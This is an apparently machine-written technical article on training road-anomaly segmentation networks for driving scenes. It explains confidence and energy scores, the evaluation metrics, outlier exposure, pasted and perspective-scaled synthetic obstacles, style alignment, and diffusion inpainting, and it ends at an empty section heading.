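# Training road-obstacle detectors on synthetic anomalies pasted into street scenes

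## What a segmentation network does with an object it has never seen

Road-anomaly segmentation marks the pixels in a vehicle's camera image that belong to objects the vehicle's recognition software has no label for, such as a mattress, a wild boar or a crate that fell off a lorry. One way to build a detector for such objects is to insert foreign objects into ordinary street images and train a neural network to mark them, in the hope that it will also mark objects it was not trained on. The method usually starts from an existing segmentation network, which gives every pixel one of its known labels even when none fits.

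### From image to label map

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to one of a fixed set of classes. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025), a survey of datasets for road safety, describes the output as a dense map with the same dimensions as the input image. The map does not separate objects of the same class, so two cars that overlap in the image form a single "car" region. For street scenes, the usual set is the 19 evaluation classes of Cityscapes, a dataset of images from European cities. These are the network's inlier classes, and they include road, building, vegetation, person and car.

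The network first turns the colours around a pixel into learned features, and from these it computes one number per class, the logit $z_c$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

The pixel takes the label of the class with the highest probability. Suppose there are only three classes, and a pixel has logits of 2 for road, 5 for person and 1 for car. The probabilities are then 0.047, 0.936 and 0.017, and the label is "person". Because the probabilities must sum to one, whatever one class loses the others gain, and a pixel that shows none of the three classes still gets one of their labels. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a then state-of-the-art network labelling a tiger "person" with high confidence.

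The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. If 10 is subtracted from each logit in the example, every class fits far worse, but the probabilities do not change because they depend only on the differences between logits. Free energy, defined as $-\log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$, retains the overall level. It is −5.07 for the original logits and 4.93 for the lowered ones. A high value means that no inlier class fits the pixel well. Some detectors use free energy directly as an anomaly score, and energy-based training adjusts it.

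### Anomalies and road obstacles

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark with real road images, defines an anomaly as an object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data. A car in an unusual colour is still a car, so it is not an anomaly. The term "road obstacle" depends on location and covers anything on the drivable surface that the vehicle must avoid, known or unknown.

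A mattress in the lane is both an obstacle and an anomaly, but some objects are only one of the two. A cow on the verge is an anomaly for a network trained on Cityscapes, which has no class for animals, but it is not an obstacle unless it walks onto the road. A car parked in the lane is an obstacle but not an anomaly. Huang and colleagues class a tree that has fallen across the road as an obstacle rather than an anomaly, because vegetation is a known class and only the tree's position is unusual. Even a perfect anomaly detector would therefore ignore the car and the tree, so the vehicle has to find them from the ordinary label map or with a separate obstacle detector.

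Class boundaries can also be vague. Chan and colleagues give cars, vans and rickshaws as an example. Partly for this reason, their benchmark has a separate obstacle task in which an object's class does not matter. In that task, a patch of road that merely looks different from the rest still counts as drivable.

### What a vehicle can do with the output

A detector gives each pixel an anomaly score. If the score is above a threshold, the system abstains, meaning that it withholds the familiar label and reports that the pixel belongs to none of the known classes. *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2020) proposes this signal so that a vehicle can start a fallback policy. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which discusses machine learning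 in general, mentions human intervention and proceeding more conservatively. In a car this could mean slowing down, handing control to the driver or planning a path around the region.

Abstention on one pixel triggers none of these by itself. An isolated flagged pixel may be noise, and it doesn't show what the object is, how far away it is or whether the car could safely drive over it. The planner needs a connected group of flagged pixels on or near its path. It also needs a sensible threshold, because the car will brake for shadows if the threshold is too low and drive into the crate if it is too high. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024) notes that the standard pixel metrics do not depend on a threshold, whereas any practical use requires choosing one.

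### The metrics on a toy image

Take an image of 1,000 pixels. Twenty are anomalous, 12 on a crate and 8 on a ball, and the other 980 are normal. A crude detector gives out only three different scores: 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Flagging every pixel at or above each score gives these counts:

| Threshold | Anomalous pixels flagged | Normal pixels flagged | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
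| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 19 | 98 | 95% | 16.2% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 980 | 100% | 2% | 100% |

Recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged pixels that really are anomalous.

- **Average precision (AP, also AUPRC)** is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each step in recall counts with the precision reached there: 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.162 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.324, or 32.4%. Random scores would get about 2%, the share of anomalous pixels.
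- **AUROC** is the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a random anomalous pixel scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting half. Here it is 94.5%, and random scores would get 50%.
- **FPR95** is the share of normal pixels that the detector flags at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous ones. Here it is 98 out of 980, or 10%.
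- **mIoU** measures ordinary segmentation. Suppose that the normal pixels are 700 of road and 280 of building, and that the network mislabels 20 road pixels as building and 10 building pixels as road. The overlap between predicted and true road, divided by their union, is 680/710; for building it is 270/300. The mean is 0.93.

Component F1 counts objects instead of pixels. Suppose the pixels flagged at the threshold of 0.9 form two regions, one with 10 crate pixels and 2 road pixels, and one with 8 shadow pixels. For each true object, Chan and colleagues take the predicted regions that touch it and divide their overlap with the object by their union with it. The union excludes pixels that belong to other true objects, so a region covering two neighbouring objects does not count as an error. This adjusted overlap, the sIoU, is 10/14 = 0.71 for the crate and zero for the ball. For each predicted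 region, they compute the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its pixels that are anomalous, which is 10/12 = 0.83 for the first region and zero for the shadow.

A cut-off τ then decides what counts. An object is a true positive (TP) if its sIoU exceeds τ and a false negative (FN) otherwise, and a predicted region is a false positive (FP) if its PPV is τ or less. At τ = 0.5 the toy image has one of each, so

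$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FN + FP} = \frac{2}{2+1+1} = 0.5$$

The benchmark averages F1 over eleven cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.75. The crate fails only at the last, where F1 falls to zero, so the mean is 0.45. The ball makes up 40% of the anomalous pixels but half of the objects, and a car that failed to detect it would hit it.

AP also depends heavily on how rare the anomalies are. If the toy image had ten times as many normal pixels with the same spread of scores, AUROC and FPR95 would not change, but AP would drop from 32.4% to 5.4%. This sensitivity is useful because nearly every pixel on a real road is normal and false alarms far outnumber correct detections. Blum and colleagues rank methods by AP because they consider AUROC-based metrics unsuitable for such unbalanced data. The same sensitivity means that AP values can't be compared directly between test sets with different shares of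 anomalous pixels.

### Low confidence as a warning sign

The simplest detector needs no further training. It treats low confidence as a sign of an anomaly, so it gives a high score to any pixel whose largest softmax probability is small. A variant uses the entropy of the probabilities, which peaks when all classes are equally likely. Other variants use the largest logit or the free energy.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured these baselines in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, the paper that introduced the PEBAL method. They used the validation set of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, which contains 100 real street images with small objects on the road. They tested two backbones (a backbone is the part of a network that extracts features). All values are percentages.

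| Score, no training on outliers | AUROC, WideResNet38 | AP, WideResNet38 | FPR95, WideResNet38 | AP, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.29 | 4.59 | 40.59 | 6.02 |
| Entropy | 90.82 | 10.36 | 40.34 | 13.91 |
| Largest logit | 93.41 | 14.59 | 42.21 | 18.77 |
| Free energy | 93.72 | 16.05 | 41.78 | 25.79 |

The score produces too many false alarms to be useful on its own, despite a respectable AUROC near 90 and an AP of 4.59, which is above the chance level of about 0.3 on this set. At an FPR95 of 40.59, the detector flags, on average, almost 700,000 normal pixels in each two-megapixel image to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. Free energy more than triples the AP without easing this problem. Its highest-scoring pixels are more often anomalous, but the hardest anomalous pixels still score no higher than many normal ones.

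Other measurements give similar results. On the hidden Fishyscapes Lost and Found test set, Blum and colleagues measured an AP of 1.8 for softmax confidence and 0.3 for random scores. The result looks even worse when objects are counted. Chan and colleagues report that, at a cut-off of 0.5, softmax confidence missed 326 of the 388 obstacles in the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* obstacle track and produced 1,503 false regions.

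Tian and colleagues explain why uncertainty can flag familiar things and miss unfamiliar ones. A network is uncertain about pixels near the boundary between two classes in its feature space, and many of these pixels belong to familiar things that are hard to classify. An unfamiliar object may not land near such a boundary, as with the tiger that the network confidently labelled "person".

These figures come from convolutional networks of around 2018 to 2021, and the same scores may perform differently on the networks of 2026. One untrained score of that period, the Mahalanobis distance, did better in the same WideResNet38 comparison, with an AP of 56.57. It measures how far a pixel's features lie from those of the training data. On Road Anomaly, a set of 60 images from the web, its AP fell to 14.37, below the 15.72 of softmax confidence. Chan and colleagues saw a similar weakness on their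 own data and attributed it to domain shift, because a score that relies on the statistics of Cityscapes also reacts to an unfamiliar road surface.

### Outlier exposure

If confidence does not fall on unfamiliar objects by itself, training can push it down. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed this in 2018 for whole images and texts under the name outlier exposure. They trained a classifier on its normal task and, at the same time, on an auxiliary set of outliers that shared nothing with the anomalies in the test. For classifiers that use softmax confidence as the score, the objective is

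$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{in}}[-\log f_y(x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{out}}[H(U; f(x'))]$$

where $f$ gives the softmax probabilities. The first term rewards the correct class on normal data. The second is the cross-entropy $H$ between the uniform distribution $U$ and the prediction on an outlier, and it is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all classes. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the image experiments. For a classifier of photographed scenes, FPR95 on unseen kinds of outliers fell from 63.5 to 28.2, and AP rose from 33.1 to 71.0.

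Segmentation needs a dense form of the same idea, in which every pixel is a training example. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk mixed the street images with whole photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, using only photographs without any Cityscapes classes. Tian and colleagues instead pasted foreign objects into the street images themselves. For example, their method can use a mask that outlines a dog to cut it out of a photograph and paste it onto the road in a Cityscapes image. The composite keeps the street image's labels, except that the pixels under the dog now carry a twentieth label, "anomaly". Training on the composite and its labels teaches the network to keep its familiar labels on the street and withhold them from the dog. The hope is that the network learns a general response to anything that fits none of its 19 classes.

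When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as artificial outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting new anomalies. A pasted dog can also have a recognisable pattern, such as a hard edge or light from the wrong direction. A network that learns to find the edge will score well on composites and still miss a real dog. Blum and colleagues included both real and synthetic images in their benchmark, partly to expose methods that detect the image editing instead of the anomaly.

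## Choosing objects and pasting them into the scene

Researchers make a training composite from a street image and a second photograph containing a foreign object. They check the second photograph for inlier classes, cut out the object, choose its size and position in the street image, and may blend its edges. They then label the composite and decide what share of the training batches composites will make up. Published methods differ at almost every step, and few papers vary one step while holding the rest fixed.

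### Source images and filtering

In *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*, Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2019) took their foreign content from ImageNet-1k, a very large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They accepted some labelling errors in exchange for diversity. ImageNet has classes for cabs and streetcars, which a Cityscapes network is already trained to recognize, and the backgrounds of its photographs contain buildings, vegetation, sky and road. Labelling these pixels as foreign wrongly trains the network to treat familiar content as anomalous.

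One way to reduce the error is to use only the part of each photograph inside the bounding box of its main object. Bevandić and colleagues compared this with using full photographs, testing on difficult street scenes from WildDash with animals from another dataset pasted in. With the boxes, AP on the animals rose only from 45.96 to 46.83, but mIoU on the ordinary classes rose from 43.68 to 47.17. The noisy labels therefore hurt ordinary segmentation more than anomaly detection. They suspect that both tasks use the same features, and that a cleaner outlier set leaves more of the features' capacity for segmentation.

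In their work on entropy maximization, Chan and colleagues instead removed COCO photographs that contained Cityscapes classes or were less than 480 pixels high or wide, which left 46,751. Filtering by object does not by itself remove familiar backgrounds such as sky or grass, or make the test objects equally unfamiliar. Chan and colleagues point out that the test data contain dogs, which share visual features with the cats in their training photographs. Tian and colleagues went further and excluded COCO photographs that contain objects from their validation and test sets.

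Cityscapes has its own source of anomalies, the "void" regions that fit none of its training classes. These already have the right camera, light and perspective, so they don't need to be pasted in. Chan and colleagues tried them before turning to COCO. The retrained network became better at finding unlabelled objects in Cityscapes but worse on Lost and Found, a set of real images with small obstacles in front of the car. AP on Lost and Found fell by 29 percentage points to 17%, because the entropy rose on many normal pixels as well as on the obstacles. They concluded that the void regions are too uniform and too specific to one dataset. Bevandić and colleagues avoided the void regions because they contain many inlier pixels.

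The street images matter too. Bevandić and colleagues kept the outliers the same and replaced Cityscapes with Vistas, a street dataset with more varied cameras, weather and times of day. AP on the pasted animals rose from 13.85 to 46.83, and using both datasets gave 53.68. The detector trained only on Cityscapes flagged much of WildDash as foreign, and a better choice of foreign objects would not have fixed that.

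### From whole photographs to cut-outs

Bevandić and colleagues shrank each ImageNet image or box to 5% of the street image and pasted it at a random position, so the pasted rectangle still contained some of its old background. Without such composites in training, a detector that saw street images and whole ImageNet photographs recognised entire foreign images with an AP above 99%, but its AP on the pasted animals was 2.94%. Adding pasted patches to the training images raised this to 45.96%. They explain that a network cannot locate a border between familiar and foreign content if it never sees one during training. Since the test images were also composites, some of the gain may come from sensitivity to the pasting.

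Pasting is not strictly necessary, since Chan and colleagues improved their detector's performance on real obstacles without it. In each epoch, they mixed 297 whole COCO photographs with the 2,975 Cityscapes training images and trained on square crops of 480 pixels. AP on Lost and Found rose from 46% to 76% after four epochs of training on at most 1,188 COCO photographs in total, about 2.5% of the filtered pool. The detector built by Bevandić and colleagues did depend on pasting, but the two studies differ in network, loss and test images, so comparing them does not establish why. One possible reason is that Chan and colleagues started from a strong segmentation network and raised its uncertainty, while Bevandić and colleagues trained a new output to separate foreign pixels from familiar ones.

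Tian and colleagues object to training on whole photographs for two reasons. Nearly every pixel in them is anomalous, so the part of the loss that handles outliers is computed on only one class, which they argue makes training unstable. The photographs also lack the surrounding street, and training without that context can damage the segmentation of inlier classes. Results from Chan and colleagues give some support to the second point. The mIoU of their main network fell from 90% to 89%, but that of a weaker network fell from 80% to 76%.

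AnomalyMix, the cut-and-paste procedure of Tian and colleagues, produces composites that each contain both familiar and foreign pixels, with the foreign ones in the minority, as on a real road. The cut object's appearance and position can change each time, so a few photographs yield a practically unlimited number of composites. Tian and colleagues used 297 COCO photographs.

The PEBAL paper offers little direct evidence that pasting itself improves detection. In its tests on Lost and Found, the whole-photograph method of Chan and colleagues scored an AP of 71.23 and an FPR95 of 5.95. A baseline that also maximised entropy, but used AnomalyMix and an extra anomaly class, scored 69.02 and 8.03. The full PEBAL method scored 78.29 and 0.81 with the same composites, so its improvement over that baseline came from its losses.

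### How many kinds of object are enough

Any object can appear on a road, but COCO has only 80 object classes. Tian and colleagues tested how much the variety of training objects matters by training PEBAL on objects from random subsets of these classes. They repeated each setting with six random seeds. The values below are means and spreads across seeds on the validation sets of Fishyscapes Lost and Found and Fishyscapes Static, the latter of which uses pasted objects.

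| Share of COCO classes | AP, Lost and Found | AP, Static |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (one class) | 53.57 ± 3.74 | 85.84 ± 1.01 |
| 10% | 55.14 ± 3.02 | 91.37 ± 1.28 |
| 25% | 55.48 ± 3.32 | 91.28 ± 1.94 |
| 50% | 56.69 ± 2.57 | 91.88 ± 0.71 |
| 75% | 57.86 ± 2.83 | 91.85 ± 0.56 |

Training with a single class is enough for most of the effect on real objects. Without any training on outliers, free energy reached an AP of 16.05 on the same images and backbone. One class raised AP to 53.57, and several dozen more raised it to 57.86. That last increase is only slightly larger than the spread between seeds, and the average with 5% of the classes, 52.16, was lower than with one. The class doesn't have to be plausible on a road, since the random draws included dining tables, laptops and clocks. On Static, AP increases more clearly up to 10% of the classes, then hardly changes.

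The number of outlier samples had a similarly small effect. With all classes available, AP on Lost and Found was 54.32 ± 1.89 using 5% of the samples and 57.34 ± 1.19 using half of them.

Variety may still matter. A single COCO class already covers many different objects, photographed from many angles. PEBAL also retrains only the last block of the network, so the network had the features that separate a crate from the road before training on composites, which may limit how much it can learn from extra classes. The Lost and Found validation set is small, and Tian and colleagues used the validation sets to select their checkpoints. They did not run the experiment on Road Anomaly, where the objects are more diverse and PEBAL's AP with this backbone was only 45.10. Averages over random draws also can't show which classes help most.

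The 2025 survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* still found little research on how the choice of outliers affects detection, and noted that current benchmarks contain few object categories. Some newer work tries to choose objects more deliberately. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) asks ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street scene, then uses an image generator to paint them in.

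### Size and position from perspective

Random placement ignores the geometry of the scene. If the 5% used by Bevandić and colleagues refers to area, a square patch in a Cityscapes image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels is 324 pixels wide wherever it is pasted. It may look the size of a large box near the car and the size of a building further down the road. *ClimaOoD* (2025) lists mismatched geometry, scale and lighting as frequent faults of copy-and-paste data.

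In *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection*, Lis, Honari and colleagues (2022) set the scale of pasted objects with a map that gives, for every road pixel, the width in pixels of a one-metre-wide object standing there. They assume a flat road and a calibrated camera with a focal length of $f$ pixels, mounted $H$ metres above the road and tilted down by an angle $\theta$. Let $z$ be the distance of a road point along the camera's viewing axis, $y$ its height relative to that axis, and $v$ its vertical position in the image, measured upwards from the centre, so that $v$ is negative below the centre.

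A pinhole camera projects the point to

$$v = f\,\frac{y}{z}$$

Because the point lies on the road, its height also satisfies

$$y = z\tan\theta - \frac{H}{\cos\theta}$$

Substituting the second equation into the first and solving for $z$ gives the distance:

$$z = \frac{H}{\cos\theta}\cdot\frac{f}{f\tan\theta - v}$$

An object one metre wide at distance $z$ covers $f/z$ pixels, so the scale map is

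$$P = \frac{f}{z} = \frac{\cos\theta}{H}\,(f\tan\theta - v)$$

The scale grows in proportion to the distance below the horizon, which lies at $v = f\tan\theta$, where $P$ is zero.

For example, suppose a camera with $f = 2000$ pixels and $H = 1.2$ metres looks straight ahead, so $\theta = 0$. At a road point 120 pixels below the image centre, $v = -120$, so $P = 120/1.2 = 100$ pixels per metre and the distance is $2000/100 = 20$ metres. At a point 24 pixels below the centre, $P$ is 20 pixels per metre and the distance is 100 metres. A crate 30 centimetres wide is 30 pixels wide at the first point and 6 at the second. The 324-pixel patch would represent an object 3.2 metres wide at the first point and 16 metres wide at the second.

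The far end of the map is sensitive to the camera angle. If the camera in the example actually points down by one degree, the true scale 24 pixels below the centre is 49 pixels per metre instead of 20, and the road point is 41 metres away instead of 100. The error is much smaller at 120 pixels below the centre, where the true distance is 15.5 metres instead of 20. Lis and colleagues suggest updating the angle while driving if it changes.

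To place objects, they lay a grid on the road with points 3.5 metres apart along it and 1 metre apart across it, shift each point randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and use a random subset of the points. They then multiply their chosen range of physical sizes, 0.25 to 0.55 metres, by $P$ to get a range in pixels. For the example camera, this range is 25 to 55 pixels at 20 metres and 5 to 11 pixels at 100 metres. The size of a cut-out is the average of its width, its height and the square root of its area.

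The method picks a cut-out that is already the right size, which avoids any traces that resizing might leave. *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation* (2018) included a second test set of composites made without resizing, in case the detector was recognising the resizing instead of the novelty. Avoiding resizing left only 31 images, compared with 369 in the resized set.

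The cut-outs are familiar objects from Cityscapes (vehicles, pedestrians, traffic signs and traffic lights). Their original physical size doesn't matter, so a car that was far away in its own image and measures 40 pixels can become a 40-centimetre object at 20 metres. This works because the network detects road obstacles rather than anomalies, so it only has to separate obstacles from the road surface.

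Lis and colleagues also gave the scale map to the network as an extra input. They tested their method on RoadObstacle21, the obstacle track of *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, and on the part of Lost and Found that excludes objects known from Cityscapes. Among the competing methods, DenseHybrid, which trains on outliers from an additional dataset, had the highest component F1 on RoadObstacle21.

| Method | F1, RoadObstacle21 | AUPRC, RoadObstacle21 | F1, Lost and Found | AUPRC, Lost and Found |
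|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lis and colleagues | 67.1 | 75.2 | 68.6 | 87.4 |
| DenseHybrid | 50.7 | 87.1 | 52.3 | 78.7 |

On RoadObstacle21, the perspective-aware detector is far better at finding whole obstacles but clearly worse at ranking pixels. AUPRC gives most weight to large, nearby objects because they fill more pixels. A detector can therefore score well by outlining one of them precisely while missing a small obstacle further away, and Lis and colleagues show an image in which a competing method does this. F1 is more relevant for a car that has to avoid every obstacle. However, the test sets contain few distinct objects, with 31 in RoadObstacle21 and only 7 in this part of Lost and Found.

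The comparison with DenseHybrid does not isolate the effect of placement, because the networks also differ. An ablation separates the two changes. "Uniform" means that the object and its position are chosen at random, without regard to scale.

| Scale map as input | Placement | F1, RoadObstacle21 | AUPRC, RoadObstacle21 | F1, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Uniform | 43.7 ± 6.6 | 73.3 ± 1.7 | 48.5 ± 6.4 |
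| No | Perspective-aware | 52.5 ± 6.7 | 70.6 ± 1.0 | 63.5 ± 3.9 |
| Yes | Uniform | 56.1 ± 1.7 | 77.1 ± 0.9 | 52.4 ± 2.6 |
| Yes | Perspective-aware | 67.1 ± 1.7 | 75.2 ± 0.1 | 68.6 ± 0.4 |

Placement alone adds 15 points of F1 on Lost and Found. On RoadObstacle21 it adds about 9, not much more than the spread over three training runs. When the network also receives the scale map, the gain on RoadObstacle21 is 11 points and the spread is small. The combination lets the network learn that a patch of a given size is a harmless leaf close to the car but an obstacle at a distance, and most of the false alarms that disappear are near the car. Replacing the scale map with image coordinates gave F1 scores of 54.8 on RoadObstacle21 and 63.8 on Lost and Found, about the same as using no map.

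RoadObstacle21 has no camera calibration, so Lis and colleagues assumed the focal length of Cityscapes and a camera height of 1.5 metres, and estimated the angle from the upper edge of the visible road. They call the estimate very rough. The method still worked even though the distant part of the map must often have been wrong, which suggests that it can tolerate some error.

The range of physical sizes is another assumption, and the best range differed between datasets. Objects of 0.5 to 0.9 metres gave the highest F1 (65.6) on the validation images for RoadObstacle21, while objects of 0.1 to 0.3 metres gave the highest (66.1) on the Lost and Found training images. The final range is a compromise. Lis and colleagues also report that using all sizes at once does worse, but their figures for this are identical to the test-set results for uniform placement, so they are not comparable with the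 validation results beside them.

### Blending and style

Even an object of the right size can stand out because of its edge. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) addressed this in instance detection, the task of finding particular known objects. Its method renders each scene several times, changing only how the object is blended in. Because the edge varies while the label stays the same, the network is less likely to rely on the edge. The method raised AP by 8 points over unblended pasting. In *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023), Gaussian blurring raised instance-detection AP from 16.53 to 17.83. Neither result transfers directly to road anomalies, where the test objects are unknown.

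*Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) blurs the whole training image, adds noise at two scales, and also blurs the test images. This makes the sharp edges of pasted objects less noticeable, but the blur could also make small, distant obstacles harder to see.

Objects from another dataset, such as COCO, also differ from Cityscapes images in colour, contrast and texture, partly because of the cameras. Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation*, argue that a network can use this difference as a shortcut and flag whatever does not look like Cityscapes. They pass each COCO object through ISSA, an image generator with an encoder that separates an image's style from its content, to combine the object's content with the style of a Cityscapes image. They then paste the restyled object at a random position, as in AnomalyMix.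 ISSA was trained only on Cityscapes, but it could still restyle objects that were not in its training data.

Zhang and colleagues compared training with and without this step on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, using the ResNet101 backbone.

| Anomaly score | AP without style alignment | AP with it | FPR95 without | FPR95 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.32 | 51.16 | 20.76 | 18.02 |
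| Largest logit | 51.79 | 67.35 | 12.61 | 9.36 |
| Free energy | 52.32 | 69.93 | 11.92 | 8.38 |

With style alignment, every score improved, and AP rose by 15 to 19 points. That is several times PEBAL's gain from adding dozens of object classes, though PEBAL used a different loss. Alignment took the detector of Zhang and colleagues from below PEBAL's AP of 59.83 on this backbone to about 10 points above it. These results support their view that a style mismatch makes composites less useful, although they report no spread over repeated runs for this comparison.

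The advantage nearly disappeared on Road Anomaly. With the WideResNet38 backbone and free energy as the score, the style-aligned detector had an AP of 46.39 and an FPR95 of 38.09, compared with 45.10 and 44.58 for PEBAL. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results to domain shift, since both detectors reacted to unfamiliar fences and to small stones on an unpaved road. Matching the objects to Cityscapes cannot prepare a network for roads that look different, and it leaves the objects' size and position random. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (2024) uses a generative model to paint the object directly into the scene, in an attempt to make it fit its surroundings as well.

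### Labels and batches

Methods differ in which part of the network learns from the anomaly labels. AnomalyMix adds a twentieth class for anomalies. Bevandić and colleagues use a separate output to distinguish foreign from familiar and train the ordinary class output only on inlier pixels, so a cab wrongly labelled as an anomaly does not directly train the class output to treat cabs as foreign.

Bevandić and colleagues also rely on the composition of their batches to reduce the effect of such errors. Each batch is about half street images, with patches pasted into them, and half ImageNet images. They paste the patches before cropping, so some street crops contain no foreign pixels. Because ImageNet is much larger than Vistas, 75 passes through Vistas correspond to only two through the full ImageNet set, or five through the subset with bounding boxes. A mislabelled cab may therefore appear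 only twice in training, while every correctly labelled car in Vistas appears 75 times.

Later recipes use far fewer outliers, often about one for every ten street images. *RbA* (2022), a detector built on a mask-based network, samples 300 of about 40,000 filtered COCO photographs and pastes an object from them into each street image with a probability of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues use the same probability.

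| Recipe | Source of objects | What the network sees | Size and position | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bevandić and colleagues | ImageNet, unfiltered | Whole images or boxes, also pasted as rectangles | 5% of the image, random position | Half of each batch, plus pasted patches |
| Chan and colleagues | COCO without Cityscapes classes | Whole photographs | No pasting | 297 per 2,975 street images |
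| Tian and colleagues | COCO, also without test objects | Masked objects in street images | Varied, random position | Composites from 297 photographs |
| *RbA* | COCO without Cityscapes classes | Objects in street images | Modified AnomalyMix | One street image in ten |
| Lis and colleagues | Known classes from Cityscapes | Masked objects on the road | 0.25 to 0.55 metres, on a road grid | A random subset of grid points |
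| Zhang and colleagues | COCO, unoccluded objects | Restyled objects in street images | Random position | One street image in ten |

Detectors are still usually trained on COCO objects pasted into Cityscapes scenes. *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects* (2024) uses a modified AnomalyMix, and *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) blends COCO objects into the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. Using similar data makes new losses and networks easier to compare, but many detectors then train on the same limited set of objects.

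## Painting anomalies into the scene with diffusion models

A pasted object keeps the light and viewing angle of the photograph it came from, and researchers can only paste objects that someone has already outlined. Inpainting avoids both limits. An inpainting model fills a chosen region of an image with new content that fits a text prompt and the surrounding pixels. Researchers can add a mattress to a Cityscapes road by selecting a patch of asphalt and entering the prompt "mattress".

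The models in this section are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation*, describe the inputs of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which they adapted to paint traffic signs. The model works on a compressed form of the image, called a latent. At each step $t$, its network receives the noisy latent, the mask of the region to fill, and the latent of the street image with that region blanked out. In training, the network estimates the noise $\epsilon$ that hides a known image. Leaving out a weight for the noise level, the loss is

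$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(\tilde{z}_t, t, C) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

where $\tilde{z}_t$ stands for the three inputs together and $C$ for conditions such as the prompt. To paint an object, the model starts from noise and removes a little at each step. Because the surrounding street is part of the input throughout, the object tends to take on the light of the scene. The result has no labels, however, and a detector needs to know which pixels belong to the object.

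### The POC pipeline

POC, short for Placing Objects in Context, paints objects into a scene with Stable Diffusion and labels them with GSAM. Pau de Jorge and colleagues introduced POC in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (2024). GSAM is an open-vocabulary segmenter, meaning that it accepts any phrase as a class. It uses one model to find the object that the phrase names and another to outline it. Neither Stable Diffusion nor GSAM needs further training.

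GSAM outlines the road when given the prompt "the road". POC then picks a region of random size and position on the road, within limits that the user sets. Only birds may appear anywhere in the image. When de Jorge and colleagues asked people to compare images with guided and random placement, 43% of answers favoured guided placement, 18% favoured random, and 39% showed no clear preference. The road fills so much of a Cityscapes image that many random positions are plausible too.

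Next, POC crops a square around the region and passes it to Stable Diffusion with the prompt "A good photo of" followed by the object's name. Stable Diffusion adjusts the object's size somewhat, so a bird comes out smaller than a bin in the same region, but the object tends to fill the region. POC has no equivalent of the scale map of Lis and colleagues, so an object far down the road can come out much too large.

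GSAM then searches the inpainted region for the named object and outlines it. This outline becomes the anomaly label. De Jorge and colleagues restrict the search to this region because GSAM often finds false matches in the full image. If GSAM finds nothing, POC rejects the image as a failed generation.

Stable Diffusion also changes pixels around the object, and sometimes alters lane markings. To undo most of this, POC blurs the outline $\tilde{m}$ with a Gaussian filter $\mathcal{G}$ and uses the result to mix the original image $x$ with the inpainted image $\tilde{x}$:

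$$\tilde{x} \leftarrow (1-m)\odot x + m\odot \tilde{x}, \qquad m = \mathcal{G}(\tilde{m})$$

Pixels well inside the object have $m = 1$ and stay as generated, while pixels far from it have $m = 0$ and revert to the original. Where $m$ is 0.3, the new pixel is 30% generated and 70% original. This blending avoids a hard edge around the object and can preserve part of a shadow or reflection next to it. De Jorge and colleagues also tried running the whole image through a generative model to blend the object in. People saw no significant improvement in 71% of cases and preferred the result in only 4%. In the other 25%, the extra pass introduced artefacts such as illegible shop signs.

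For training, de Jorge and colleagues made three versions of each Cityscapes image, or about 8,900 composites, using two lists of objects. One contains the names of the COCO classes that earlier methods pasted, and the other has 25 objects chosen as plausible obstacles, such as wheelie bins, dumped sofas and sheep, along with less likely ones such as crocodiles.

De Jorge and colleagues also painted the 25 objects into three sets of test images, drawn from Cityscapes, IDD (Indian roads) and ACDC (fog, rain, snow and night). These test sets include inpainted cars, people and other inlier classes, so a detector that merely flags generated pixels will raise false alarms. The researchers describe this safeguard only for the test sets.

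### Inpainted and pasted objects compared

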